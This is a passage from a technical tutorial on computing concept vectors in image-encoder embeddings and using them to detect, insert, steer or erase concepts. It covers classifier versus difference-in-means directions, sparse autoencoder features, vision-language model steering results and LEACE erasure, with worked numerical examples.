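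Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% a distracting source that partly overlapped with the signal, and 30% noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings and correlated each estimated vector with the true pattern. The logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso-type penalty and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty. Converting the weights raised all three correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance with the label, which is equivalent to the difference in means, was also in this range. The weights varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because the weights depend on the noise, which differed between datasets.

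The ridge-type penalty helped because it moves a classifier vector towards the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, the ridge solution is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). As λ rises from 0 to 1 to 10, the angle between this solution and the difference in means falls from 39 to 22 to 4 degrees, and the AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.93. A strongly penalised classifier vector therefore points in almost the same direction as the difference in means. However, choosing the penalty that gives the most accurate classifier would not lead to such a large λ here, because a large λ lowers the accuracy.

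Neither direction solves the problem of confounding, because if grass is more common in the striped images, it enters both. The directions differ in how they treat variation unrelated to the concept, like the brightness in the example. The difference in means leaves this variation out, apart from sampling noise, while a classifier gives it weight to better separate the two sets.

### Testing which vector matches the real change

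Pahde and colleagues tested the distinction on image classifiers. They needed images in which they knew what the concept did to the network's internal numbers, so they built three datasets:

- In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, they wrote a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
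- In FunnyBirds, a generator of artificial birds, they created ten classes that differ in a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random.

They made a counterfactual pair for each test image and took the difference between the network's outputs for the two versions as the true direction for that image. They then computed concept vectors from labelled images and averaged each vector's cosine with these true directions. The pattern-based CAV had a higher average cosine than the SVM vector at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM vector had the higher AUC. Scaling the entries of the network's output beforehand improved the classifier vectors, but the pattern-based CAV still matched the true directions better.

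This test favours a writing direction because it defines the correct direction as the change that the concept causes. That standard suits a vector meant for editing but not one meant for detection, for which Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier vectors. They used the inner layers of convolutional networks, so their results don't show how large the gap is for the final embedding of CLIP or DINOv2.

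The choice of vector also affects TCAV scores, which depend on the sign of the class's sensitivity along the vector. In the two-dimensional example, a head with weights (0, 1) uses only the second entry, so it does not respond to the concept. Its sensitivity along the difference in means is correctly 0, but along the classifier vector it is −0.62, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the concept lowers the class's score. Pahde and colleagues showed the same effect in a toy model that did not use the concept. When they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity along the SVM vector changed.

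TCAV can be checked on networks trained on FunnyBirds, because each class has only one part that identifies it. A correct vector for this part should give a TCAV score far from 0.5, and the greatest possible distance is 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, the pattern-based CAV reached this maximum for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier vectors fell short. For ResNet18, every method reached it. This distance is the same above and below 0.5, so a vector that points the wrong way could also reach the maximum.

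Finally, they retrained the networks with a penalty on using the concept vector. VGG16's accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp was 28% before retraining, 36% after retraining with the SVM vector and 69% after retraining with the pattern-based CAV. For ResNet18 on the brightened X-rays, however, the logistic regression vector did better, reaching 74% compared with 67% for the pattern-based CAV.

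### Learning both directions without labels

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat reading and writing as separate from the start and learn a pair of directions for every concept. They work with the vectors that a network assigns to patches of an image, and assume that each patch vector has the form

x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + distractors + constant.

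Here sᵢ is the writing direction of concept i and αᵢ is its strength in the patch. A good reading direction wᵢ is orthogonal to the distractors and to the writing directions of all other concepts. The dot product wᵢ·x then depends only on αᵢ, apart from a constant.

Their method needs no concept labels. It searches for linear detectors that each respond to a limited group of patches, and estimates each writing direction with the conversion formula of Haufe and colleagues. To guide the search, it also shifts the patch vectors to a point where every detector is on its decision boundary, and favours directions for which the network's prediction becomes uncertain there too. A person or a labelled dataset must then supply the concept names.

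The difference in means can mix other concepts into the vector. Suppose a patch that shows a car never shows a tree. If half of the patches without a car show a tree, the difference in means for "car" contains the car direction minus half of the tree direction. In one of their changes to the conversion formula, Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute the covariance only over patches that show the concept, using differences in how strongly they show it. This alone does not help with an ordinary probe. If both sets have the same covariance and w is the best linear classifier, the formula applied to the positives returns exactly the difference in means, including the unwanted tree direction. The reading direction must also not respond to the other concepts, so the method adds a penalty that pushes each wᵢ towards a right angle with every other sⱼ.

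The researchers first tested the method on artificial vectors with eight entries, three concepts and two distractors. It recovered the three writing directions almost perfectly. The error in the concept strengths was 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the right-angle penalty. In a separate test, even when they supplied the true strengths, the conversion formula did not recover the directions reliably until they restricted it to patches with the concept.

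The true directions in trained networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images step by step to increase the score along a reading direction, and recorded the direction in which the patch vectors moved. For about 90% of the concepts in ResNet18 and EfficientNet, this movement had a cosine above 0.7 with the learned writing direction. This shows that the two directions in a pair correspond to each other, but it is weaker evidence that they match the named concept, because the reading direction determined how the images changed.

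With labelled images and a single embedding per image, a practical approach is to keep two vectors for each concept, a classifier vector to measure the concept and a difference-in-means vector to change it.

### Vectors from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to separate a concept from everything else. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, describe its two parts, an encoder that turns the embedding into feature activations and a decoder that turns these back into an embedding. In the version that Zaigrajew and colleagues used,

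z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h, while a constraint keeps most activations at zero. It needs many images but no labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues made the dictionary 32 times as long as the embedding, which gives 24,576 features for 768 entries, and allowed only 64 of them to be active in any image. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as stripes or grass.

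This encoder is a small component separate from the frozen image encoder φ. A row of W_enc is a reading direction, because it multiplies the embedding to produce a feature's activation. A column of W_dec is a writing direction, because the feature adds it to the reconstruction.

Labelled images are used after training to find the features that match a concept. Each method gives every feature a weight based on its activations in the positive and negative images, then combines the rows or columns using these weights.

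| Method | Weight of each feature | Matrix for the final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means on features | Difference in average activation | Decoder |
| SAS (sparse activation steering) | The same, after removing rare and shared features | Decoder |
| Probe on features | Weights of a logistic regression with a lasso-type penalty | Decoder |
| S&PTopK (selection and projection) | Weights of a second logistic regression on 16 selected features | Encoder |
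| AurA on features | 2(AUC − 0.5) where the AUC is above 0.5 | Decoder or encoder |

The autoencoder adds almost nothing to the first method. If z₁ and z₀ are the average activations in the two sets, the vector is W_dec(z₁ − z₀) = W_dec z₁ − W_dec z₀, which is the difference between the average reconstructions. If the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly, this equals the ordinary difference in means. Only dropping or reweighting features can improve on it.

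Sampling noise is one reason to drop them. Suppose a single feature represents the concept and its average activation differs by 1 between the sets, while 1,000 irrelevant features each differ by about 0.02 by chance. If these chance errors are independent and the decoder columns have length 1, they add up to a vector of length √1000 × 0.02 ≈ 0.63. The cosine between the result and the concept feature is then only about 0.85. With 15 irrelevant features, it is above 0.99. Zaigrajew and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that such filtering is essential for getting useful vectors from an autoencoder.

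SAS keeps features that are active in a large enough share of the images and drops those that are active in both sets. Cross-validation picks the threshold that gives the best AUC. Suppose it is 30%. SAS then keeps a stripes feature that is active in 90% of the positives and 2% of the negatives. It drops a fur feature that is active in 70% and 65%, because both sets share it. It also keeps a grass feature that is active in 60% and 10%, although grass is a confounder. The filter removes noise and shared context, but it can't correct a poor choice of images. A person can look at the images that activate each remaining feature most strongly and delete the grass feature by hand, which is not possible with an ordinary difference in means.

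Medians behave differently on features than on embeddings because most features are inactive in most images. A feature that is active in fewer than half the images in each set has a median of zero in both, so a difference in medians drops it, even if it is active in 40% of the positives and none of the negatives.

The choice between encoder and decoder should depend on how the feature weights were computed. A difference in average activation describes how the features change, so the decoder turns it into a writing direction. A probe's weights describe how to detect the concept from the features, so the encoder turns them into a reading direction, if one ignores the ReLU and the limit of 64 active features. S&PTopK follows this rule. The probe method that passes classifier weights through the decoder does not, and its result is neither the best detector nor an estimate of the average change.

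An autoencoder for 768-entry embeddings with these settings has about 38 million weights, 19 million in each matrix, while an ordinary concept vector has 768 numbers. Each image encoder needs its own autoencoder because their embedding spaces differ. Storing the embeddings of a million training images takes about 3 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number. The autoencoder is trained once per encoder, and the same dictionary can then be used for any number of concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the training as resource-intensive and difficult to tune, and say that results vary between encoders depending on the quality of the autoencoder. For one or two concepts, training an autoencoder is hard to justify before trying the simpler vectors.

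Wittenmayer and colleagues trained their autoencoder on CLIP's patch vectors instead of the single final embedding, so they could show where in an image each feature is active. They named each feature without labelled images, by choosing from many words the one whose CLIP embedding was closest to the feature's decoder column. This method finds candidate features quickly, but vectors from a patch-level autoencoder need a further check before anyone applies them to the final embedding, because the network processes patches and the final embedding differently.

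### Settings that change the result

The difference in means has no settings, but a classifier's penalty λ has to be chosen. With 1,000 images and 768 entries per vector, a plane can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the classifier has found the concept. Unpenalised logistic regression also has no best solution then, because scaling up weights that separate the sets always lowers the loss. A reasonable way to choose λ is to try powers of ten and compare them by cross-validation.

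AUC on held-out images is the right criterion for a detector, but it favours the reading direction, so it is less suited to choosing a vector for editing. If counterfactual pairs are available, a better criterion for editing is the average cosine between the vector and the change in activations from one version of an image to the other. Pahde and colleagues used this criterion in their experiments, and also found that an SVM vector can change with the random seed when there are few images.

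A probe also needs an intercept, the offset b, because embeddings are rarely centred on zero and the weights would otherwise have to compensate. Suppose we add 5 to the second entry of every embedding in the two-dimensional example. A least-squares classifier with labels of +1 and −1 still finds the 39-degree direction if it has an intercept. Without one, its direction is proportional to (26, −0.8), only 2 degrees from the difference in means, and its AUC drops from 0.99 to 0.93. Some SVM software penalises the intercept along with the weights, which causes a milder form of the same problem. Subtracting the overall average from all embeddings before training avoids both problems. The intercept is not part of the concept vector, but it is useful as a threshold for detection.

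Many people standardise the data before training, by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation s_j. This often helps a classifier, but the resulting vector belongs to the standardised space, and the two kinds of direction need opposite conversions:

- For a reading direction, divide each weight by s_j.
- For a writing direction, multiply each entry by s_j.

The reason is that, as Pahde and colleagues proved, multiplying an entry of the embedding by γ multiplies the difference in means in that entry by γ but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by γ. Omitting the conversion can make the vector less accurate. In a simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the covariance with the label matched the true pattern at 0.96 or better, but the correlation, which divides by the standard deviations, reached only 0.87.

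Some heads take embeddings scaled to length 1, and for these the concept vector should be computed from embeddings scaled the same way. It helps to save the length of the difference in means before scaling the concept vector itself to length 1, because that length is the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. In the two-dimensional example, it is 2.

The last step is to check the vector's sign. The difference in means always points towards the concept, and a probe's weights do so if the positives have the higher label. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one program can return v and another −v from the same data. If v·(μ₁ − μ₀) is negative, the vector needs to be reversed. Projection removal gives the same result for v and −v, but scaled addition with the wrong sign adds the concept when it should suppress it.

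## Inserting or suppressing a concept by adding a scaled vector

The simplest way to edit an embedding is to move it a chosen distance along the concept vector:

h′ = h + αv.

The edit multiplies the concept vector v by a number α and adds the result to the embedding h. The head then receives h′ = h + αv instead of h. A positive α inserts the concept and a negative α suppresses it. For h = (2, 1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.5, the edited embedding h′ is (2.3, 1.4, 2).

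Because v has length 1, the projection score changes by exactly α:

v·h′ = v·h + α(v·v) = v·h + α.

In the example, the projection score rises from 2.0 to 2.5. It would rise by the same amount with any vector of length 1, even a random one, so a higher score isn't evidence that the edit inserted the concept. The edit's effect on the head is more informative.

### When the edit changes a decision

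With a linear head, the edit changes each class's score by α(u·v), the same amount for every image. To overturn a decision, it has to raise the score of another class by more than that of the current winner. If class A leads class B by a margin m, the edit makes B win when

α(u_B − u_A)·v > m.

Suppose the zebra weights are (1, 0.5, −1), the horse weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), and both offsets are zero. For h = (2, 1, 2), the horse score is 2.0 and the zebra score is 0.5, a gap of 1.5. Adding the stripes vector v raises the zebra score by 1 and the horse score by 0.7 per unit of α. The gap therefore shrinks by 0.3 per unit, and the decision changes to "zebra" when α exceeds 5. The embedding h has a length of only 3. If adding v changed both scores equally, no α would change the decision.

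Adding the same αv to every image has the same effect on a linear head as adding α(u·v) to the class's offset b, so it doesn't make the head less dependent on the concept. If a ruler raises the score for "malignant" by 2, the scores of two photographs that differ only in the ruler still differ by 2 after the edit. With two classes, the images also stay in the same order from least to most malignant. To reduce the head's dependence on the ruler, α has to differ between images.

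### Two-layer heads and rescaled embeddings

In a two-layer head, the effect of a given α depends on the image. The first layer usually passes its weighted sums through ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Suppose one unit's weights have a dot product of 1 with v, and the head adds twice the unit's output to the zebra score. The unit's input is 1 for one image and −1 for another.

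| α | Change in zebra score, input 1 | Change in zebra score, input −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +4 | +2 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 |

A small step has no effect on the second image because the unit stays inactive. Suppression has no further effect on the first image once the unit reaches zero. No simple formula gives the α that flips a decision, so finding it requires running the head on the edited embeddings. Edits inside a network have the same complication at every later layer.

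CLIP compares images with texts by cosine, so its users often rescale embeddings to length 1. If they do this only before the edit, just the scale of α changes. For a raw embedding of length 10, a step of 2 corresponds to a step of 0.2 after rescaling. If they rescale again after the edit, the projection score no longer changes by α. An embedding of length 1 with projection score s then has the new score

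(s + α) / √(1 + 2αs + α²).

With s = 0.1, a step of 0.5 gives a score of 0.52 instead of 0.6, and a step of 2 gives 0.90 instead of 2.1. The second rescaling also shrinks the part of the embedding at right angles to v, to 86% of its size for the smaller step and 43% for the larger one. As α grows, all image embeddings approach v and become indistinguishable. If the head compares the embedding with one text vector per class, without offsets, the second rescaling divides all class scores by the same number, which changes the head's confidence but not its decision.

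### Choosing the size of the step

A natural starting point for the size of α is the gap between the average projection scores of the two sets of images, v·(μ₁ − μ₀). In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average embedding was (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the gap along the difference in means, v = (1, 0), is 2. Setting α = −2 moves the concept mean onto the no-concept mean.

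Along the classifier vector, (0.78, −0.62), the gap is only 1.56. A step of α = −1.56 moves the concept mean to (−0.22, 0.98). A probe using this vector gives that point the same score as the no-concept mean, (−1, 0), but the two points are 1.25 apart. The edit covers only 61% of the required distance in the first entry and raises the second, which the concept does not affect. The result resembles a brighter image without the concept. The concept does not affect the score of a head with weights (0, 1), but this edit changes that score by 0.98. A longer step of −2.56 corrects the first entry but moves the second to 1.6.

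A step equal to the gap is right on average, but images differ in how strongly they show the concept. One can instead choose a target score t and compute a separate step for each image:

α = t − v·h.

Doumanoglou and colleagues set target scores for the vectors of individual image patches. Each target is the average score of examples with or without the concept, or a high or low quantile of those scores.

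But the projection score can include more than the concept. For example, a bright image with the concept might be at (1.5, 0.6). Since the concept adds 2 to the first entry, the same image without it would be at (−0.5, 0.6). A target of −1 along the difference in means gives α = −2.5 and moves the image to (−1, 0.6). This step is too long because it removes some of the brightness along with the concept.

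Measuring the concept with a classifier vector w, but still moving the embedding along v, largely avoids this error. The step that brings the classifier's score to t is

α = (t − w·h) / (w·v).

With w = (1, −0.8), v = (1, 0) and t = −1, the classifier's score for the bright image is 1.02, so the step is −2.02. This moves the image to (−0.52, 0.6), almost exactly where it should be. This is one reason to use separate directions for reading and writing.

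The third option is to use held-out images to test several values of α, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the gap. For each value, one records how often the head's decision changes as intended and how much accuracy falls on images the edit should not affect. The smallest value that achieves the intended change is usually safest, since Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that excessive steering can degrade a model's performance.

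Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the choice of α, the factor that scales the vector, as an open research question. The best α for one measure may be poor for another, and there is no agreed way to combine the measures. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, uses a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its components is low. For example, a success rate of 0.9 and a preservation rate of 0.3 give 0.45. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that using the harmonic mean may bias the choice of α. To avoid the problem, they tested only removal by projection, which has no α to tune.

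Values of α from different papers are rarely comparable. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of the patches that show an object and expresses the step as a multiple of this average vector's length, so α = 1 is a step of that length. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, α = 1 is half the gap between the means.

### Overshoot and conditional edits

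A fixed negative α shifts every image as if it showed the concept. With α = −2, the no-concept mean moves from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0), where few real images lie. Only about 2% of the images without the concept have a first entry that low.

Subtracting the vector from an image that lacks the concept can cause an error on an image the head had classified correctly. Suppose a ruler raises the score for "malignant" by 2, and the head classifies a lesion as malignant if its score is above zero. A malignant lesion photographed without a ruler has a score of 0.5, so the head classifies it correctly. Subtracting 2 lowers the score to −1.5, and the head then classifies the lesion as benign. Adding a concept that is already present also overshoots, moving (1, 0) to (3, 0).

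The remedy is to suppress the concept only where a detector finds it:

h′ = h − gv if w·h is above a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise,

where g is the gap between the means along v. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold halfway between the two sets misclassifies 16% of each set if the detector uses the difference in means, but only 5% if it uses the classifier vector. Detecting with the classifier vector and editing along the difference in means therefore leaves 95% of the no-concept images untouched. The other 5% still move by the full distance of 2, and 5% of the images with the concept keep it.

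A gradual rule avoids the sudden jump at the threshold. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, use one to keep unwanted concepts out of images produced by diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. They subtract αv from the vector of each patch, with

α = max(β(v·h), 0),

where β sets the strength. A patch with a negative score stays unchanged, and a patch with a high score changes a lot. In their example, a vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy gave high scores to the patches that produced Snoopy, but low scores throughout pictures of Pikachu and an ordinary dog.

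The rule assumes that a score of zero means the concept is absent. This is often wrong for the embeddings of a frozen encoder. In the earlier stripes example, a plain horse had a score of 0.6. A simple correction is to measure from the average score t of images without the concept:

α = −max(v·h − t, 0).

In the two-dimensional example, this leaves half of the no-concept images unchanged. The average shift across all no-concept images is 0.4, compared with 2 for the fixed step. The threshold rule with the classifier vector shifts them by only 0.1 on average, but it makes a few large errors instead of many small ones.

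### Tests of insertion

Doumanoglou and colleagues also edit patch vectors to produce counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in concepts that would alter a classifier's prediction. They work with the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet18, which is close to the frozen-embedding setting. ResNet18 averages its final patch vectors and applies a linear layer, so adding αv to every patch has the same effect as adding αv to the averaged embedding. By the algebra above, a long enough step will change the prediction if v raises another class's score relative to the predicted class's. A changed prediction is therefore only weak evidence that the edited embedding resembles one from a real scene with the added concepts.

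Researchers have measured how well insertion works in vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, which a language model uses to answer questions about the picture. Researchers edit the tokens without changing the picture or the question, then check whether the answer mentions the inserted concept.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested LLaVA-Next, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model of 7 billion parameters. For each of 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, they computed a difference in means from the tokens inside the language model. They added this vector, at various strengths, to every image token of pictures from one class to make the model describe the other class. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, rated how far each answer had moved towards the new class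 and whether it was still coherent. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human graders.

The edits changed the model's answers in predictable ways. When the researchers added "pizza" to a picture of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. Edits worked better in early layers than in later ones. The researchers suspected that the later layers no longer use the image tokens, and found that setting all of these tokens to zero after layer 12 had little effect on the coherence of the answers.

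Vectors computed from the names of the classes instead of pictures worked no better than random vectors. These text vectors came from the language model, not from CLIP's text encoder, so the result doesn't rule out inserting concepts into CLIP embeddings with CLIP's own text vectors.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared probe weights directly with class averages. They computed vectors for six colours from synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and tested them on 60 photographs, ten for each colour. To change colour A into colour B, they edited each token as follows:

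h′ = h − (v_A·h)v_A + (v_A·h)v_B.

This removes the token's component along A and adds the same amount along B, so the step size varies from token to token. Changing each photograph to each of the other five colours gave 300 edits per model. An edit succeeded if the model then named the new colour.

| Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probe weights | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
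| Probe weights limited to their main principal components | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class average minus overall average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The class averages were the only vectors that worked well on all three models. This fits the distinction between reading and writing directions, but the training images may explain part of the difference, because the probes learned from pictures with several objects and the averages came from pictures with only one. The edit also determines the step size, and a vector with a low projection score produces a small step. The 3.7% result therefore doesn't show that raw probe weights would fail at every strength.

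Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, successfully used probe weights to insert or suppress concepts. With a driving simulator, they produced pictures that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained probes on the inner vectors of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, then added or subtracted the probe weights, scaled by a suitable factor, and asked the model to describe the picture briefly.

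In the researchers' examples, steering removed a pedestrian from the description, turned one traffic barrel into two, and changed a truck's left blinker to its right one. It failed to change the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, which the probes had also struggled to detect. The researchers report that the rest of each description remained accurate, but in the example with the missing pedestrian, a stop sign also became a yield sign. They chose these examples as representative, so the examples show that probe weights can insert and suppress concepts, but not how reliably.

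De Senneville and colleagues obtained a direction from the vision-language model itself. They asked it a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculated how small changes to the image tokens would affect the answer. The resulting direction raises the score of the new answer relative to the old one as fast as possible, at least for small steps. They compared it with class averages and with probes trained by ridge regression, using Qwen3-VL-4B and real photographs. They tested the edits with a different question from the one used to find the direction.

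At α = 1, their method changed the reported colour to the intended one in 83.5% of cases, using 16 images for each of four colours. With 256 images per colour, the probe succeeded in 57.0% of cases and the class averages in 39.8%. The probe did better than the averages, the opposite of what Savietto and colleagues found. Ridge regression may be part of the reason, because its penalty moves the probe's weights towards the difference in means. But when the task was to change the name of the object, the probe succeeded in only 5.0% of cases and the averages in 28.0%.

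De Senneville and colleagues also compared side effects after adjusting α so that each method succeeded in 40% of cases. This is fairer than using the same α for every method, because a weak edit causes few side effects. In the test covering 570 attributes, such as whether an object is hanging, the edits also changed the name the model gave the object in 19.7% of cases with class averages, 16.8% with the probe and 4.7% with their method.

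A high success rate doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept. For a linear head, the direction that raises a class score fastest is the head's weight vector u, regardless of what the concept looks like in real images. The researchers warn that their method makes it easier to attack a model with small changes to an image's pixels. The low rate of side effects is better evidence that their directions are specific to the concept.

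Unlike edits to a frozen embedding, these experiments change many token vectors instead of one, and the edited tokens then pass through many nonlinear layers. Success also depends on the text the language model generates, so an edit can fail because the model makes little use of the changed tokens. With a linear head on a frozen embedding, one can calculate in advance whether an insertion will change the decision, but it is still an open question whether the edited embedding resembles that of a real image with the concept.

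Researchers have tested this less than removal, although the image pairs in the benchmark of Zaigrajew and colleagues would allow such a test. One could take the embedding h₀ of a clean image, add the watermark vector, and compare the result with the embedding h₁ of the watermarked version. The remaining error, as a share of the original distance, is

‖h₀ + αv − h₁‖ / ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the cosine between v and the true change h₁ − h₀ is c, adding αv to h₀ with the best possible α leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance between h₀ and h₁. This is 71% for a cosine of 0.7 and 44% for a cosine of 0.9.

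## Removing a concept by projection or least-squares erasure

Scaled addition with a fixed α shifts every embedding by the same amount, so a linear head depends on the concept as much as before. Projection removal chooses α separately for each image. It sets α = −v·h, which gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

After the edit, the projection score is v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0 for every image, because v has unit length. For h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score before the edit is 2.0 and the edited embedding is h − 2.0v = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

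For a linear head with weights u, the score after the edit is

u·h′ = (u − (u·v)v)·h.

Editing the embeddings therefore has the same effect as removing the component along v from the head's weights, which takes one edit instead of one per embedding. The zebra weights (1, 0.5, −1) become (0.4, −0.3, −1).

The plain horse (1, 0, 2) from the earlier stripes example has a score of 0.6. Projection removal moves it to (0.64, −0.48, 2) and lowers its zebra score by 0.6, although it had no stripes to remove. A variant uses the target-score step from the previous section, with the average of the images without the concept, t = v·μ₀, as the target:

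h′ = h − (v·h − t)v.

With t = 0.6, the plain horse's embedding doesn't change, and the embeddings of the horses with faint and bold stripes both become (1, 0, 2). The two versions differ by the constant vector tv. A head trained on the edited embeddings can compensate for this difference through its offsets, but an existing head can't, so it usually works better with the variant.

### Two goals that need different tests

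Sometimes the goal is to make an existing head stop using a concept, as with the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs. In other cases, even a newly trained probe should be unable to recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays for diagnosis. The recipients could train a probe to detect which patients had a chest tube, and so learn about their past treatment.

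Achieving either goal does not guarantee the other. In the two-dimensional example, a head with weights (0, 1) does not use the concept even without an edit, but a new probe detects it with an AUC of 0.99.

The reverse can happen when the concept images are confounded. In the earlier example of striped animals on grass, stripes alone added (0.6, 0.8, 0), but the difference in means was (0.6, 0.8, 0.6). Projecting out this vector makes the average embeddings of the two sets equal, so no linear probe can predict stripes in such images better than a constant guess. But adding stripes to a single image still moves its edited embedding by (0.16, 0.21, −0.44), about half as far as it moves the unedited one. A head that uses grass would respond as if the image had less grass.

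### When linear probes cannot recover a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when linear probes fail. For a concept that is either present or absent, these three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss or the squared error.
- The average embeddings with and without the concept are equal: μ₁ = μ₀.
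- Every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the concept label.

The first statement defines linear guardedness. A constant guess is the same for every image. If 30% of the images show the concept, the best constant guess under the logistic loss is a probability of 0.3.

If both groups have the same average embedding, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, provided the loss is convex. Because of convexity, replacing the probe's predictions within each group by their average can't increase the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, that average is also its prediction for the group's average embedding, which is the same for both groups. The averaged predictions are therefore a constant guess that does at least as well as the probe.

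Equal means are also necessary. Take a logistic probe whose weights are zero and which always predicts π, the share of images with the concept. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Unless the means are equal, this is not zero, and small weights along the difference in means lower the loss.

The theorem is about losses and doesn't cover how well a linear score ranks images. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 even when the means are equal. For example, suppose a score is 0 for every image without the concept, 1 for 90% of images with it, and −9 for the other 10%. Both means are 0, but the AUC is 0.9. A probe trained to the optimum of the logistic loss would not find this score, because the optimal probe gives every image the same score.

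An affine edit h′ = Ph + b changes the difference in means from δ = μ₁ − μ₀ to Pδ, so by the theorem it achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0, whatever the constant b. Projection removal along δ meets this condition on the images used to compute δ. Projection removal along any other direction leaves a fraction of the difference equal to the sine of the angle between that direction and δ. This fraction is 44% when the cosine of the angle is 0.9 and 87% when it is 0.5.

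In the two-dimensional example, the classifier vector (0.78, −0.62) is 39 degrees from the difference in means. Projecting out the classifier vector leaves 62% of the gap between the means, now along (0.62, 0.78). The remaining gap is 1.25 and the standard deviation within each group is 1.33, so a new probe reaches an AUC of Φ(1.25 / (1.41 × 1.33)) = 0.75. The old probe gives every edited embedding the same score, so testing only that probe would suggest that the concept was gone. Projecting out the difference in means instead reduces the AUC of any new probe to 0.50.

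### Deriving the smallest sufficient edit

Projecting out the difference in means often changes more than necessary. In the example it sets the first entry to zero, which also deletes the effect of brightness on that entry. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change, ‖h′ − h‖². For one binary concept, with overall mean μ and total covariance Σ, the formula is

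h′ = h − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The formula can be derived in four steps. Let w = Σ⁻¹δ, which is the direction of a least-squares classifier without a penalty.

1. A linear score a·h has the same average in both groups if a·δ = 0. Every entry of the edited embedding must be such a score, apart from a constant.
2. The covariance of a·h with the classifier's score w·h is aᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ = a·δ. The permitted scores are therefore exactly those that are uncorrelated with the classifier's score.
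3. For each entry of h, the closest permitted score is what remains after a least-squares regression of that entry on w·h. The slopes of these regressions are Cov(h, w·h) / Var(w·h) = δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).
4. Subtracting the slopes times w·(h − μ) gives the formula.

LEACE thus measures the concept with the classifier's direction but moves the embedding along the difference in means. The slopes in step 3 are the pattern that Haufe and colleagues' formula gives for the classifier. The whole edit is the two-vector step from the previous section, with the average classifier score as its target. Because the derivation treats each entry separately, the solution doesn't depend on how much weight each entry gets in the squared change. Belrose and colleagues proved that the solution is the same for every norm that comes from an inner product. They also give a version for concepts with several classes.

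In the two-dimensional example, δ is (2, 0), μ is zero and Σ has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The classifier direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.8x₂ from the first entry. This leaves 0.8x₂, the best linear prediction of the first entry from the second.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Remaining mean gap | AUC of a new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
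| None | (x₁, x₂) | 100% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Projecting out the classifier vector | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 62% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Projecting out the difference in means | (0, x₂) | 0% | 0.50 | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0% | 0.50 | 1.36 |

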